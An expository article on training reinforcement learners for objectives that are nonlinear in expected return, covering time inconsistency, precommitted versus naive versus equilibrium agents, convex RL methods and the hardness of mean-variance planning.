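# Training reinforcement learners on objectives that are nonlinear in expected return

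## Why some objectives break step-by-step planning, and three ways to act

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. In the standard version, the designer assigns a number to each thing the agent may do, and the agent looks for the behaviour that makes the sum of those numbers largest on average. Most of the field's methods rely on splitting a long task into single steps. If the agent chooses well at every step, taking into account the value of where the step leads, it has chosen well for the whole task.

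Some goals lack this property. An investor may want a high average gain but dislike variance, the spread of the gain around its average. A delivery fleet operator may cap the fleet's average energy use. A traffic engineer may want the average delays on two roads to be about equal. Each of these goals applies a nonlinear function to an average. An agent pursuing such a goal can find, halfway through a task, that the plan it first judged best no longer looks best, even though nothing unforeseen has happened and its goal hasn't changed. Economists and control theorists call this time inconsistency. The four main responses are to hold the agent to its first plan, let it replan at every step, look for a plan that none of its later decisions would overturn, or give it a different goal.

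### Planning one step at a time

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation; a stationary policy depends only on the current state. The return, R, is the total reward of one run. Later rewards are sometimes discounted, which means multiplied by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. Because of chance, the same policy can yield different returns in different runs. The standard objective is the expected return E[R], the average return over all possible runs, weighted by their probabilities.

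The Bellman equation finds the best policy for this objective without comparing whole policies. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, give it for tasks of fixed length. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Then

Q(s, a) = E[r(s, a)] + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ open to the agent there. After the last step Q is zero, so one can fill in the values for the last step, then for the step before it, and so on back to the start. This backward calculation is dynamic programming.

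The maximum is inside the sum, so the agent can pick the best action in each next state without considering what happens in the others. This works because the overall expected return is the weighted average of the expected returns in each branch, so an improvement in one branch always improves the whole. For example, if a task branches on a fair coin flip and changing an action after heads raises the expected return there by 4, the change raises the expected return from the start by exactly 2, whatever the agent does or receives after tails.

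The plan that is best from the start therefore stays best from every state it leads to, which is Bellman's principle of optimality. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, write this as an identity between what remains of the plan that was best at time 0 and the plan an agent would choose if it started planning now. A problem is time-inconsistent when these two plans differ.

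### A coin toss and a change of mind

A problem small enough to solve by hand shows how step-by-step planning fails. An agent can either leave immediately with a certain return of 0.5 or enter a game that starts with a fair coin flip. The game ends with a return of 0 on tails, while on heads the agent chooses a return of either 4 or 8. Its objective is E[R] − Var[R]/4, the expected return minus a quarter of the variance. Mean-variance objectives like this one have been standard in finance since Harry Markowitz's 1952 work.

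Judged from the start there are three plans to compare.

- Leaving has no variance and scores 0.5.
- Entering and taking 4 gives 4 or 0 with equal probability. The mean is 2 and the variance 4, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1.
- Entering and taking 8 gives 8 or 0. The mean is 4 but the variance is 16, so the score is 4 − 4 = 0.

The best plan is to enter and take 4. Randomising does not improve on it, because an agent that takes 8 with probability p on heads scores (1 − p)², which is highest at p = 0.

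After the coin lands heads, the agent applies the same objective to what lies ahead. Both options now have zero variance, so it compares a score of 4 with a score of 8 and takes 8. This reverses its original plan, which already covered heads, so new information doesn't explain the change.

The law of total variance explains this. The variance of the return is the sum of two parts: the variance that remains after the coin lands, averaged over heads and tails, and the variance of the two branch averages. Here the first part is zero, so all the variance lies between the branches. At the start, the agent is penalized for that variance, and taking 4 on heads reduces it by bringing the good branch closer to the bad one. Once the coin has landed heads, the tails branch is no longer possible, so the agent has no reason to settle for 4.

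The preference for 4 may look perverse, since 8 is better in every run where the choice comes up. Variance penalises returns above the mean as heavily as those below it, which many people consider a defect of the objective. The same conflict arises in a later fairness example, whose objective never favours refusing a gain that comes with no loss, so the conflict does not depend on this defect.

Not every mean-variance problem contains a conflict, either. If the weight is c instead of a quarter, entering and taking 4 scores 2 − 4c, and entering and taking 8 scores 4 − 16c. When c is below 1/6, taking 8 is best both before and after the toss. When c is above 3/8, leaving is best, so the choice on heads never comes up. The conflict arises only between those values, where the best plan at the start includes an action that the agent will later prefer to change.

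### What a memory of past reward can repair

Nonlinearity alone does not cause the trouble. Everything turns on whether the nonlinear function goes inside the expectation or outside it.

In the first case, f is inside the expectation. The objective E[f(R)] scores the return of each run with f and averages the scores. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that should collect exactly three apples. With a reward of 1 per apple, the objective is to minimize the expected distance between R and 3. A policy that looks only at the current state cannot do this, because at the same spot the agent should pick up an apple if it has two and leave it if it has three. State augmentation solves this by adding a summary of the past to the state. Ávila Pires and colleagues use a running total that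 they call the stock, which starts at −3 and rises by 1 with each apple. The agent tries to finish with the stock as near zero as it can. Starting the same agent at −2 makes it collect two apples.

With the stock c in the state, the recursion works again. At the end of the run, the value is f(c). At every earlier step, it is the maximum over actions of the expected value of the next state and stock. The objective is now an ordinary expected final reward in a larger state space. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that, for tasks of bounded length without discounting, their version of dynamic programming, which tracks the whole distribution of returns, can optimise E[f(R)] for any f. They also trained one agent to reach various specific final scores in the video game Pong, with the initial stock determining which score it aims for.

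The result is weaker when task length is unbounded. Suppose an agent can either wait, for no reward, or take a reward of 1 and stop. Its objective is the probability that its discounted return exceeds zero. Waiting one more step before taking the reward doesn't lower this probability, because a discounted reward is still positive. Waiting and taking are therefore tied at every step, and an agent that breaks the tie in favor of waiting never collects the reward. Ávila Pires and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring, among other conditions, that f have no jumps and a bounded slope. Marthe and colleagues also note that the running total adds a continuous dimension to the state, and that the resulting algorithms are much more computationally demanding.

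Among objectives that vary continuously with the return distribution, dynamic programming without augmentation can exactly optimise only the expected return, the exponential utilities (1/λ) log E[exp(λR)], and objectives that rank policies the same way as one of these. Marthe and colleagues prove this for undiscounted tasks of fixed length. Exponential utilities work because exp(λ(a + b)) = exp(λa) exp(λb), so reward already collected is a common factor that cancels in every comparison.

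Their proof identifies two properties that an objective needs, and these distinguish the apple example from the coin example. Under the translation property, adding the same constant to two returns never reverses their ranking. The apple objective lacks this property. A fresh agent ranks a return of 3 above a return of 1, but an agent that already holds two apples would rather collect one more than three more. To rank returns correctly, the agent needs to know how much it has already collected, and the stock provides that number.

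Mean-variance does not have this problem, because adding a constant to the return raises the mean and leaves the variance unchanged. But it violates the independence property, which requires that mixing each of two return distributions with the same third one, in the same proportion, not reverse their ranking. In the coin example, a sure 8 ranks above a sure 4, but mixing each half and half with a return of 0 gives scores of 0 and 1 respectively, which reverses the ranking.

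Recording past reward doesn't fix this, because the agent has collected nothing on either heads or tails, so the stock adds no information. To prefer 4, the agent would need a reason to care about the tails branch, which did not happen. Ávila Pires and colleagues call the corresponding condition indifference to mixtures, and they prove that it is necessary even when the agent tracks the stock. For any objective that lacks it, there is some decision problem in which an agent that picks the best-looking action at each step falls short of the optimum, even if it starts from a correct account of the best attainable returns. Marthe and colleagues rely on a classical theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that any continuous objective with the independence property ranks return distributions as some expectation E[f(R)] does. In this sense, step-by-step planning requires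 an objective that is linear in the probabilities.

When an increasing function f is applied outside a single expected return, f(E[R]) has the same best policy as E[R], so step-by-step planning still works. For example, the square root of an average is largest when the average is largest. Planning can break when a nonlinear function of one expectation appears alongside another term, as in mean-variance objectives, or when the function combines several expectations.

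Conditional value-at-risk, the average return over the worst fraction τ of runs, falls between the two forms. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 that one can maximise it by choosing the right initial stock and then maximising the expectation of a fixed function of the stock and the return. Once the initial stock is set, the agent can plan step by step. But the agent calculates that stock at the start, and if it repeated the calculation halfway, for the worst fraction of the runs still possible, it could get a different answer. Augmentation here lets the agent carry out its original plan but doesn't ensure that it would choose the same plan again if it recalculated.

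### A general form

Björk and Murgoci (2008), in *A Theory of Time Inconsistent Optimal Control*, gathered many of the problem cases into one expression. Let X be the final state of the process; if the state includes the reward so far, X can simply be the return. The agent maximises

E[F(X)] + G(E[X]).

The first term is an ordinary expected reward. The second applies a function G to an expectation, and when G is nonlinear the recursion no longer holds. The mean-variance objective has this form because Var[X] = E[X²] − (E[X])². For the objective E[X] − (γ/2)Var[X], where γ is now the degree of risk aversion, Björk and Murgoci take F(x) = x − (γ/2)x² and G(x) = (γ/2)x².

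In the coin example γ is 1/2, so F(x) = x − x²/4 and G(x) = x²/4. Switching from 4 to 8 on heads looks better once heads has come up, but worse from the start. Judged on heads, F falls by 8 and G rises by 12, a net gain of 4. Judged from the start, heads has probability one half, so the expected value of F falls by half as much, 4. The mean rises from 2 to 4, so the G term rises by G(4) − G(2) = 3, and the net change is −1. If the rise in G had also halved, to 6, the two judgements would agree.

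The fuller version of the objective, from Björk, Khapko and Murgoci (2016), in *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time*, is E[F(x, X)] + G(x, E[X]), where x is the agent's current state. It contains a separate source of conflict, because F may depend on x. For example, an investor who cares about the logarithm of the gain over present wealth has a new objective each time wealth changes, even without the G term. Huang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency*, list non-exponential discounting as a further source. An agent whose discount rate depends on how far off a reward is will change the relative weight it gives two future dates as they approach. These conflicts look alike in the agent's behavior, and much of the theory treats them together, but a result proved for discounting does not automatically hold for a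 nonlinear G.

Fairness objectives fit the general form when G takes several expectations as inputs, as in Huang and colleagues' criterion. Suppose two people receive returns, and the agent maximises the smaller of their two expected returns. If a fair coin lands tails, the first person gets 4 and the second gets nothing. If it lands heads, the agent can give 4 to the second person or 2 to each. Before the flip, the agent plans to give the second person 4 on heads, because this makes both expected returns 2, while splitting makes them 3 and 1. Once the coin lands heads, that plan would leave the first person with nothing, so the agent prefers to split. Researchers call this kind of objective, u(E[R]) with R now a list of returns, the scalarised expected return. They call E[u(R)], which applies u before taking the expectation, the expected scalarised return.

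Under an expectation constraint, the goal is to maximize expected return while keeping expected cost at or below a limit d. This corresponds to a G that is zero when expected cost is at most d and minus infinity otherwise. The theory of Björk and colleagues does not cover this constraint directly, because their equations use the derivative of G, and this G is discontinuous at d. The obstacle to step-by-step planning is still the same. Whether the agent may take an expensive action on heads depends on how much cost it expects to incur on tails.

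### How often a policy does what

Another description of policies makes it easier to see which parts of a problem stay linear. The occupancy measure records how often, in expectation, a policy visits each state and takes each action there. For discounted tasks, Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

ω(s, a) = π(a | s) · (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ p(s at time t),

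where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, γ is again the discount factor, and the factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to one. For short tasks without discounting one can simply count expected visits. In the coin example the plan to enter and take 4 has an occupancy of 1/2 on the pair "heads, take 4" and zero on "heads, take 8".

Expected return is linear in the occupancies because it is the sum of each occupancy times its reward. The occupancies that some policy can achieve form a convex polytope, a many-sided solid with flat faces, and finding the best expected return is a linear program over it. A limit on expected cost adds another linear constraint, so Milosevic and Scherf class problems with such limits as linear programs too. Utilities or constraints that are nonlinear in the occupancies turn the task into a general nonlinear program, to which dynamic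 programming no longer applies. If the utility is concave, like the fairness objective above, and any constraints are convex, the problem is still convex and efficient methods exist. The mean-variance objective doesn't meet this condition because its squared-mean term is convex.

Because a constrained problem is a linear program, one can efficiently compute the plan that is best from the start, but the agent's later selves may not want to follow it. Each later self starts from its own state, with its own set of achievable occupancies, and may well choose differently if it applies the limit d afresh to that set. The coin example shows the same shift. The agent's choice on heads has an occupancy of at most one half when measured from the start, but an occupancy of one when measured from heads. A linear objective ranks the options the same way in both cases, but a nonlinear one may not.

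### Three kinds of agent

The economist Robert Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, gave the classic answer to what an agent does when the plan that is best now will not look best later, though he was studying a different source of conflict. He considered a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time, faces no risk, and discounts future satisfaction by its distance from the present. He showed that this consumer will stick to the original plan only if the discounting is exponential, at one constant rate. Otherwise the consumer keeps revising the plan, even when every expectation about the future comes true.

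A consumer who does not notice this inconsistency keeps making plans and abandoning them; Strotz called this person a spendthrift. One who does notice it can respond in two ways. The first is precommitment, which means binding one's later conduct, accepting a loss if necessary. Strotz admitted that he had his own salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, which meant forgoing interest. When binding is impossible, the consumer can use consistent planning, which means giving up the plan that looks best and choosing "the best plan among those that he will actually follow." *On the Equilibrium Strategies for Time-Inconsistent Problems in Continuous Time* (He and Jiang, 2021) sorts the resulting behaviour by whether the agent knows it is inconsistent and whether it can commit its future selves.

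The typology carries over to nonlinear functions of expected return, and the coin example separates all three types.

The precommitted agent works out the best plan from the start and follows it without revision. It enters, and on heads it takes 4.

The naive agent also works out the best plan from the start and enters, expecting to take 4. On heads, it solves the problem again and takes 8. It ends up following the plan that scored lowest of the three when it made its first decision.

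The equilibrium agent treats its later self as another player whose choice it can predict but not control. A policy is an equilibrium if no self can gain by changing only its own action, given what later selves will do. If the coin lands heads, the later self takes 8. So at the start, entering is worth 0 and leaving is worth 0.5, and the agent leaves. In a game this short, you can find the equilibrium by reasoning backward from the last choice. Longer problems need an extended form of the Bellman recursion.

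| Agent | At the start | On heads | Expected return | Variance | Score judged from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | Enters | Takes 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Naive | Enters, expecting to take 4 | Takes 8 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| Equilibrium | Leaves | Would take 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The equilibrium agent's caution depends on the numbers. When the weight on variance is between 1/6 and 7/32, entering and taking 8 still scores more than 0.5, so the equilibrium agent enters, correctly predicting that it will take 8. The naive agent does the same thing by mistake, so an observer could not tell the two apart from their behaviour alone.

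Different literatures use different names for these agents. Philosophers often call an agent that keeps to its first plan resolute, after Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), though McClennen's resolute chooser keeps to the plan by resolve, without needing an external device. The equilibrium agent is also called a sophisticated agent or a consistent planner, and its policy is called a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a term from game theory. Lesmana and Pun report that some control theorists call a policy dynamically optimal if it takes, at each moment, the first action of the plan that is best from that moment. The naive agent makes the same choices, but an agent could also make them aware that its plan may change, having decided that only its present judgement counts.

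The last column of the table shows how the self at the start judges each agent, and the precommitted agent comes first. The self on heads would prefer the naive agent, which gets 8 there against the precommitted agent's 4. The naive agent also has the highest expected return, an average of 4. The equilibrium agent does worse than the naive agent on both measures, but it is the only one of the three in which no self has a reason to depart from its part in the policy. The precommitted agent would gain on heads by switching to 8, and the naive agent would have gained by leaving at the start, had it known what was coming. Björk and colleagues therefore call it unclear what "optimal" means in such problems, since the answer depends on the time and state from which the policy is judged.

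Strotz had encountered the same difficulty when considering welfare. "The individual over time is an infinity of individuals," he wrote, and he compared them to brothers who take turns controlling a family estate, each with his own view of how much the others should get. Saying which type of agent does best then requires deciding whose objective counts, which the objective itself does not determine.

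## The case for fixing the plan at the start

If an objective ranks actions one way at the start of a run and another way later, someone has to choose which ranking to use. For most trained systems the obvious choice is the ranking at the start, because the designer writes down one objective and judges the system by it once, over the whole run. For example, an operator who caps a delivery fleet's average energy use means the average over all days, busy and quiet together, not a cap that starts afresh at noon on a busy day. On this view, the precommitted policy is what the designer asked for, and any policy that scores lower from the start meets that request less well.

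Fixing the plan at the start is harder to justify for Strotz's consumer, because the later selves have to live on whatever the earlier ones leave, which is some reason to respect their judgement. That reason doesn't apply to a fleet controller, which has no welfare of its own that depends on how much energy is left at noon.

Commitment is also easier for a trained network than for the consumer in Strotz's model. Once training ends and the weights stay fixed, the network maps each state to action probabilities. In the coin example, a network trained to enter and take 4 will output "take 4" on heads. It doesn't choose again by computing a mean or variance at that point, so the designer needs no further device to enforce the plan.

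If the objective depends only on the occupancy measure, the agent can carry out the plan without even remembering its past states and actions. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) relies on a classical result for discounted tasks. If a policy has occupancies d(s, a), even if it uses the whole history, then the stationary policy that chooses action a in state s with probability d(s, a) / Σ d(s, a′), summing over actions a′, has exactly the same occupancies and therefore the same score.

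### A convex problem without a Bellman equation

There is a good way to find the plan for one large class of objectives, the concave functions F of the occupancies. A function is concave if the average of any two occupancy measures scores at least the average of their scores. Researchers call the field convex reinforcement learning, or reinforcement learning with general utilities when F need not be concave. Two much-studied objectives in the class are closeness to an expert's occupancies and the entropy of the states visited, which is highest when the agent spends equal time in all of them. The class also includes the fairness objective, but variance objectives generally need their own methods.

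Concavity helps because the set of achievable occupancies is convex. To achieve a weighted average of two occupancy measures, the agent tosses a weighted coin before the run and follows one of the two policies throughout. The convexity also follows from the equations that define the set. For every state s,

Σ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′),

where the first sum runs over actions, the second over all previous states and actions, and p₀ is the distribution of starting states. The equations say that the time spent in a state must match the rate at which the agent starts there or arrives from elsewhere. They are linear, and a concave function on a set defined by linear equations and non-negative entries has no false peaks: any local maximum is a global one. If the transition probabilities are known and the problem is small, ordinary convex optimisation finds the best occupancies,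 and dividing as above turns them into a policy.

An objective that is concave in the occupancies need not be concave in the policy, because averaging policies does not average their occupancies. Suppose an agent goes left or right twice, and one policy always goes left while another always goes right. Tossing a coin at the start to choose between them leads to left-left half the time and right-right the other half. If their action probabilities are averaged instead, the agent tosses a coin at each step and reaches all four destinations equally often. Hazan and colleagues use a six-state example to prove that the entropy of the occupancies need not be concave in the policy. *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity* (2024) studies the general class of problems with a convex structure that the learner can reach only indirectly, here by changing the policy.

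### The temporary-reward loop

A learning agent usually doesn't know the transition probabilities. Hazan and colleagues therefore break the problem into a series of ordinary reinforcement learning problems, each with its own temporary reward. Their algorithm keeps a weighted mixture of policies, starting with a single arbitrary one, and repeats four steps.

1. Run the mixture and estimate its occupancies.
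2. Compute the gradient of F at those occupancies. This is one number per state, or per state and action, giving the rate at which F would rise if the agent spent more time there. Use these numbers as the reward.
3. Train a new policy on this reward with any standard method.
4. Add the new policy to the mixture with a small weight η, multiply the old weights by 1 − η, and start again.

For entropy, the temporary reward of a state is −log d(s) − 1, which is highest for the states the mixture visits least, so the new policy goes toward those states.

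The loop works because a concave function never rises above its tangent. If some achievable occupancy measure scores higher than the current one, the tangent rises in its direction by at least the difference in score. The new policy is the best one for the tangent, so to first order, moving towards it improves the score at least as much as moving towards the better measure would. Each round closes a fraction η of the remaining gap, while the curvature of F adds an error proportional to η². Hazan and colleagues prove that (10β/ε) log(10B/ε) rounds bring the mixture within ε of the optimum if the estimates and the training in each round are accurate enough, where β bounds how fast the gradient can change and B bounds its size. The gradient of entropy is unbounded where a state has no visits, so they smooth entropy slightly, and the bound on the number of rounds then grows in proportion to the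 number of states.

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) recasts the loop as a game between two players, one choosing rewards and the other choosing policies. If the first player always sets the reward to the gradient at the average occupancy so far, and the second responds with the best policy for that reward, the result is a version of Hazan and colleagues' method. Other choices for the two players give known algorithms for imitation and constrained problems. With suitable learning rules for both players, the average of the first K occupancy measures comes within a constant times 1/√K of the optimum.

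### Why the last policy can fail

These guarantees apply to the mixture, but the last policy trained can be arbitrarily bad. For example, suppose an agent can move freely between two rooms. Let x and y be the shares of time it spends in each, so x + y = 1, and let the objective be log x + log y. The best division is half and half. The temporary rewards are 1/x per unit of time in the first room and 1/y in the second, so at the optimum both equal 2. The agent then collects the same reward whatever it does, so a learner that maximises this reward has no reason to prefer dividing its time over staying in the first room forever.

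Away from the optimum, the learner prefers one room and overshoots. If the mixture has x = 0.6, the rewards are about 1.67 and 2.5, and the best response is to spend all the time in the second room. By itself, that policy scores minus infinity, because it spends no time in the first room and the score includes the log of that time. If the designer kept only this policy and measured again, the first room would have the higher reward and the learner would switch to it. Updating the mixture with η = 0.1 instead moves x from 0.6 to 0.54, then to 0.486, then back up to 0.537. From the second round on, the score stays within 0.006 of the best possible.

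Freezing the reward at its final value does not solve the problem. Zahavy and colleagues prove that for some objectives no fixed reward has the same set of optimal policies as the objective. Every fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy, but the objective may require randomness. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest possible case, with one state and two actions. If the objective is the entropy of the actions, the agent should choose each action half the time, and both deterministic policies score zero.

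For small problems, a designer can deploy the mixture or convert it into a single policy with the formula above. Neither is easy with neural networks, because the mixture requires storing every network from training, and averaging the weights of several networks does not average their behaviour. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) shows the problem in constrained tasks, where the temporary reward combines the task reward with a penalty whose weight changes during training. In one task, a simulated walker has to move forward while keeping its height below a limit. Learning looked steady when averaged over several training runs, but within a single run the agent swung between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, which met the limit but failed the task. In a two-state problem, the average of the successive policies converged when the policies were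 tables, but averaging the parameters failed when they were networks.

Moskovitz and colleagues damp the cycling by moving both the policy and the penalty weight along twice the current gradient minus the previous one. They prove that the last policy then converges when the algorithm works directly on occupancies, but they have no such proof for networks. In experiments, the method ended training with higher scores than the alternatives on all five control tasks they had chosen for causing oscillation, and the walker learned to move forward on its knees. One alternative fixed the penalty weight at the average final weight from other runs. It also scored lower, as the two-room example would suggest, since even with the right reward a learner may settle on the wrong one of several tied policies.

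A learner can also avoid jumping to a corner by taking small steps. In the two-room problem, it could change x by a small multiple of the slope, 1/x − 1/y, and then measure again. At x = 0.6 the slope is about −0.83, so x falls a little. At x = 0.5 the slope is zero, so the learner stays where it is, whereas a full optimiser could choose any x because all are tied. Policy-gradient methods work this way, adjusting the policy's parameters slightly in a direction that raises the objective.

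### How far the guarantees reach

Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning*, combine small steps with a learned model of the occupancies. In each round they fit the model, which can be a neural network, to the states the current policy visits, use it to compute the temporary reward, and take one policy-gradient step. For concave objectives they prove that the final policy comes within ε of the global optimum. The number of samples needed grows as 1/ε⁴ and with the number of parameters in the occupancy model, but not with the number of states.

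The proof depends on an assumption about the policy's parameters that deep networks may not satisfy. The objective rises along the straight line from any suboptimal occupancy measure to the best one. If a small change in the parameters can move the occupancy measure a short way along that line, the learner cannot get stuck at a suboptimal policy. Barakat and colleagues note that a table with a separate entry for each state and action meets the assumption, and that relaxing it further is delicate. A network shares its weights across states, so changing what it does in one state can change what it does in others, and a small change in its weights may not be able to move the occupancy measure along the line. Without concavity, Barakat and colleagues prove only that the gradient becomes small, which can also happen at a poor policy.

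Barakat and colleagues tested whether the method scales in tasks where agents learn from demonstrations. On a grid with 100 joint states, counting visits worked fairly well. With 1,000 and 10,000 states, the fitted model did much better than counting, and in a combat task from the game StarCraft II, counting was not feasible. They describe these results as a proof of concept.

Constraints make a guarantee for a single policy more valuable. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, point out that when a guarantee covers only the average over training, one policy's slack can offset another's violation, so the deployed policy may still break the limit. Their method maximises entropy minus a penalty on the squared excess over the limit. For problems with finitely many states, and under conditions on the parameters like those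 of Barakat and colleagues, they prove that the last policy is nearly optimal and nearly within the limit. In their experiments, the later policies stayed reliably within the limit on a grid world, which the theory covers, and on two continuous-control tasks beyond its scope.

*SEMDICE* (Lee, Sun and Abbeel, 2025) searches for the best occupancies directly instead of computing a sequence of policies. It uses stored data from any earlier policies and a term that keeps the solution close to that data. The search is a single convex minimisation, and its solution gives one stationary policy. On small problems the method converged to the optimum. For continuous states, however, it represents the unknown functions with neural networks, so the problem is no longer guaranteed to be convex, and the version that can be computed from samples is biased unless the environment is deterministic.

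Some of the strongest results on sample efficiency are still for mixtures of policies. In *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026) show that the number of samples needed to come within ε of the optimum grows as 1/ε², up to an additional error that depends on the policy class. This is the same rate as for ordinary rewards in comparable settings. Their guarantee is for a mixture that draws at random from all the policies produced during training. For constrained problems, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) call such a mixture "impractical" in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* and prove guarantees for the last policy instead.

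None of these global guarantees covers the deep networks used in practice. Milosevic and Scherf argue that this matters less than it seems. The ordinary expected return is also far from concave in a network's weights, so people who use deep reinforcement learning already accept local optima. Actor-critic methods, which improve a policy in small steps with the help of learned value estimates, can use the temporary reward in place of a fixed one, and Milosevic and Scherf expect them to do about as well as before. Q-learning does not carry over directly, because it relies on the Bellman equation for the best policy. Their argument shows that nonlinearity adds no new kind of obstacle for actor-critic methods, but it doesn't show that the local optimum is a good one. A designer who trains a network on such an objective will get a fixed policy, but it is much less certain that the policy will be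 the best one.

### When the plan looks wrong halfway through

A precommitted policy can look perverse partway through. In the fairness example, if the coin lands heads, the agent gives the second person 4 and the first person nothing, although it could give each of them 2. If the designer cares about whoever is worse off, it seems odd to build a system that ignores that person once the coin has landed.

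A defender of precommitment would reply that the system has not ignored the objective, which compares averages over all runs. Runs where the coin lands tails still count after it lands heads in a particular run. Only the first person gains in the tails runs, and the plan makes up for this on heads. An observer who applies the objective afresh on heads leaves out the tails runs, and so judges the plan by a different standard from the one the designer set.

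The defender can add that, when the objective is concave, the plan is optimal at every step for some ordinary reward. That reward is a gradient of the objective at the best occupancies, held fixed so that Bellman's principle applies. Moskovitz and colleagues make the corresponding point about constrained problems, where the policy they converge to is optimal for the final weighted reward. In the fairness example, one can freeze the weights at 1/4 for the first person and 3/4 for the second. On heads, giving 4 to the second person is then worth 3 and splitting is worth 2, so a later self that used these weights would carry out the plan. It objects only if it recalculates the weights from its own position.

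The reply has limits. Frozen weights may rate other choices as highly as the plan, as in the two-room problem, where they leave the agent indifferent. The weights also depend on where runs begin. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) notes that a constrained problem may have no policy that is optimal from every state. If someone switched on the fairness system only after coins had landed heads, it would give the first person nothing every time, and the average that justified this would no longer exist. Someone who faces the choice only once may also reject an average over many runs as the right standard, but that is a separate dispute about what fairness requires.

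The designer's judgement may also change. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* that the objective used to evaluate a system after deployment can differ from the one used in training. They therefore train the policy against the worst objective in a set around the expected one, and they test this method on exploration and on the safety training of a language model. The method keeps the plan fixed while hedging against a change of objective, but only against changes the designer thought to include in the set.

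Finally, a fixed network keeps an agent committed to its plan only as long as nobody plans again during the run. The method of Bagatella and colleagues trains a large family of policies in advance, then searches it for a good one when the designer specifies an objective. Searching once, before the task begins, produces a precommitted policy. But if the system searches again halfway through, treating its current state as a new start, it becomes a naive agent, even though its weights haven't changed.

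## Computing a mean-variance plan

The precommitted plan is harder to find for a mean-variance objective than for the concave objectives above, because mixing policies now lowers the score. Let c be the weight on variance, a quarter in the coin example. The objective E[R] − c Var[R] expands to

E[R] − c E[R²] + c (E[R])².

The first two terms are linear in the probabilities of the different returns, and the third is convex. Suppose an agent chooses between two policies at random before the run, following one with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. If their mean returns are m₁ and m₂, the mixture scores c · p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₂)² less than the weighted average of their scores, because the gap between the means adds variance. In the coin example, an even mixture of leaving and entering to take 4 scores about 0.61, while the average of their scores is 0.75.

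A mixture is therefore never better than the best of its parts, and some deterministic policy is always optimal. The best plan lies at a corner of the set of achievable return distributions. Each corner may be a local optimum, so a learner that improves its policy in small steps may stop at a corner that is not the best one.

Randomising can help if the designer caps variance instead of penalising it. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) gives an example with a single decision. The first action's reward has a mean and variance of 0, the second's has a mean and variance of 1, and the cap is 1/2. A deterministic agent must take the first action and earns nothing, but an agent that takes the second action a quarter of the time earns 1/4 on average, with a variance of 7/16, which is within the cap.

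The variance of the return also depends on more than how often the agent takes each action. In another of their examples, the first reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. An agent that remembers the first reward can choose the opposite, so the total is always 1. An agent that chooses at random takes each action just as often and has the same mean, but its variance is 1/2. The two policies have identical occupancies, so the methods of the previous section cannot distinguish them. Adding the reward so far to the state solves this part of the problem. E[R] and E[R²] are then both linear in the occupancies, and the squared mean is the only nonlinear term left in the variance.

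### How hard the search can be

Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy has at least a given mean and at most a given variance. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide every case. Even deciding whether a zero-variance policy exists is NP-hard.

Their proof turns a puzzle known to be hard into a decision problem much like the coin example. The puzzle is to split a list of positive whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Each run of the decision problem starts with a fair coin flip. On heads, the run ends immediately with a return of 0. On tails, the agent passes through one state for each number and chooses whether to gain or lose that amount. The variance is zero only if every run has the same return, so the agent must choose signs that make the longer runs return 0 too, as in 5 − 3 − 2 = 0. Any such choice solves the puzzle.

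The same construction also works for a penalty of c times the variance. If the gains and losses add up to S, the score is S/2 − cS²/4. With c = 3, the score is 0 when S = 0 and negative for every other whole number, so the best score is 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

For an agent that remembers its accumulated reward, this difficulty comes from large reward values. If every reward is a whole number between −K and K, the running total over T steps has at most 2KT + 1 possible values, and Mannor and Tsitsiklis can decide the zero-variance question in time polynomial in K and the size of the problem. For other variance levels, they approximate the solution by restricting the mean to a narrow interval, minimising E[R²] by linear programming, and repeating this for the next interval. Linear programming is enough because the squared mean is nearly constant within each interval and the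 rest of the problem is linear.

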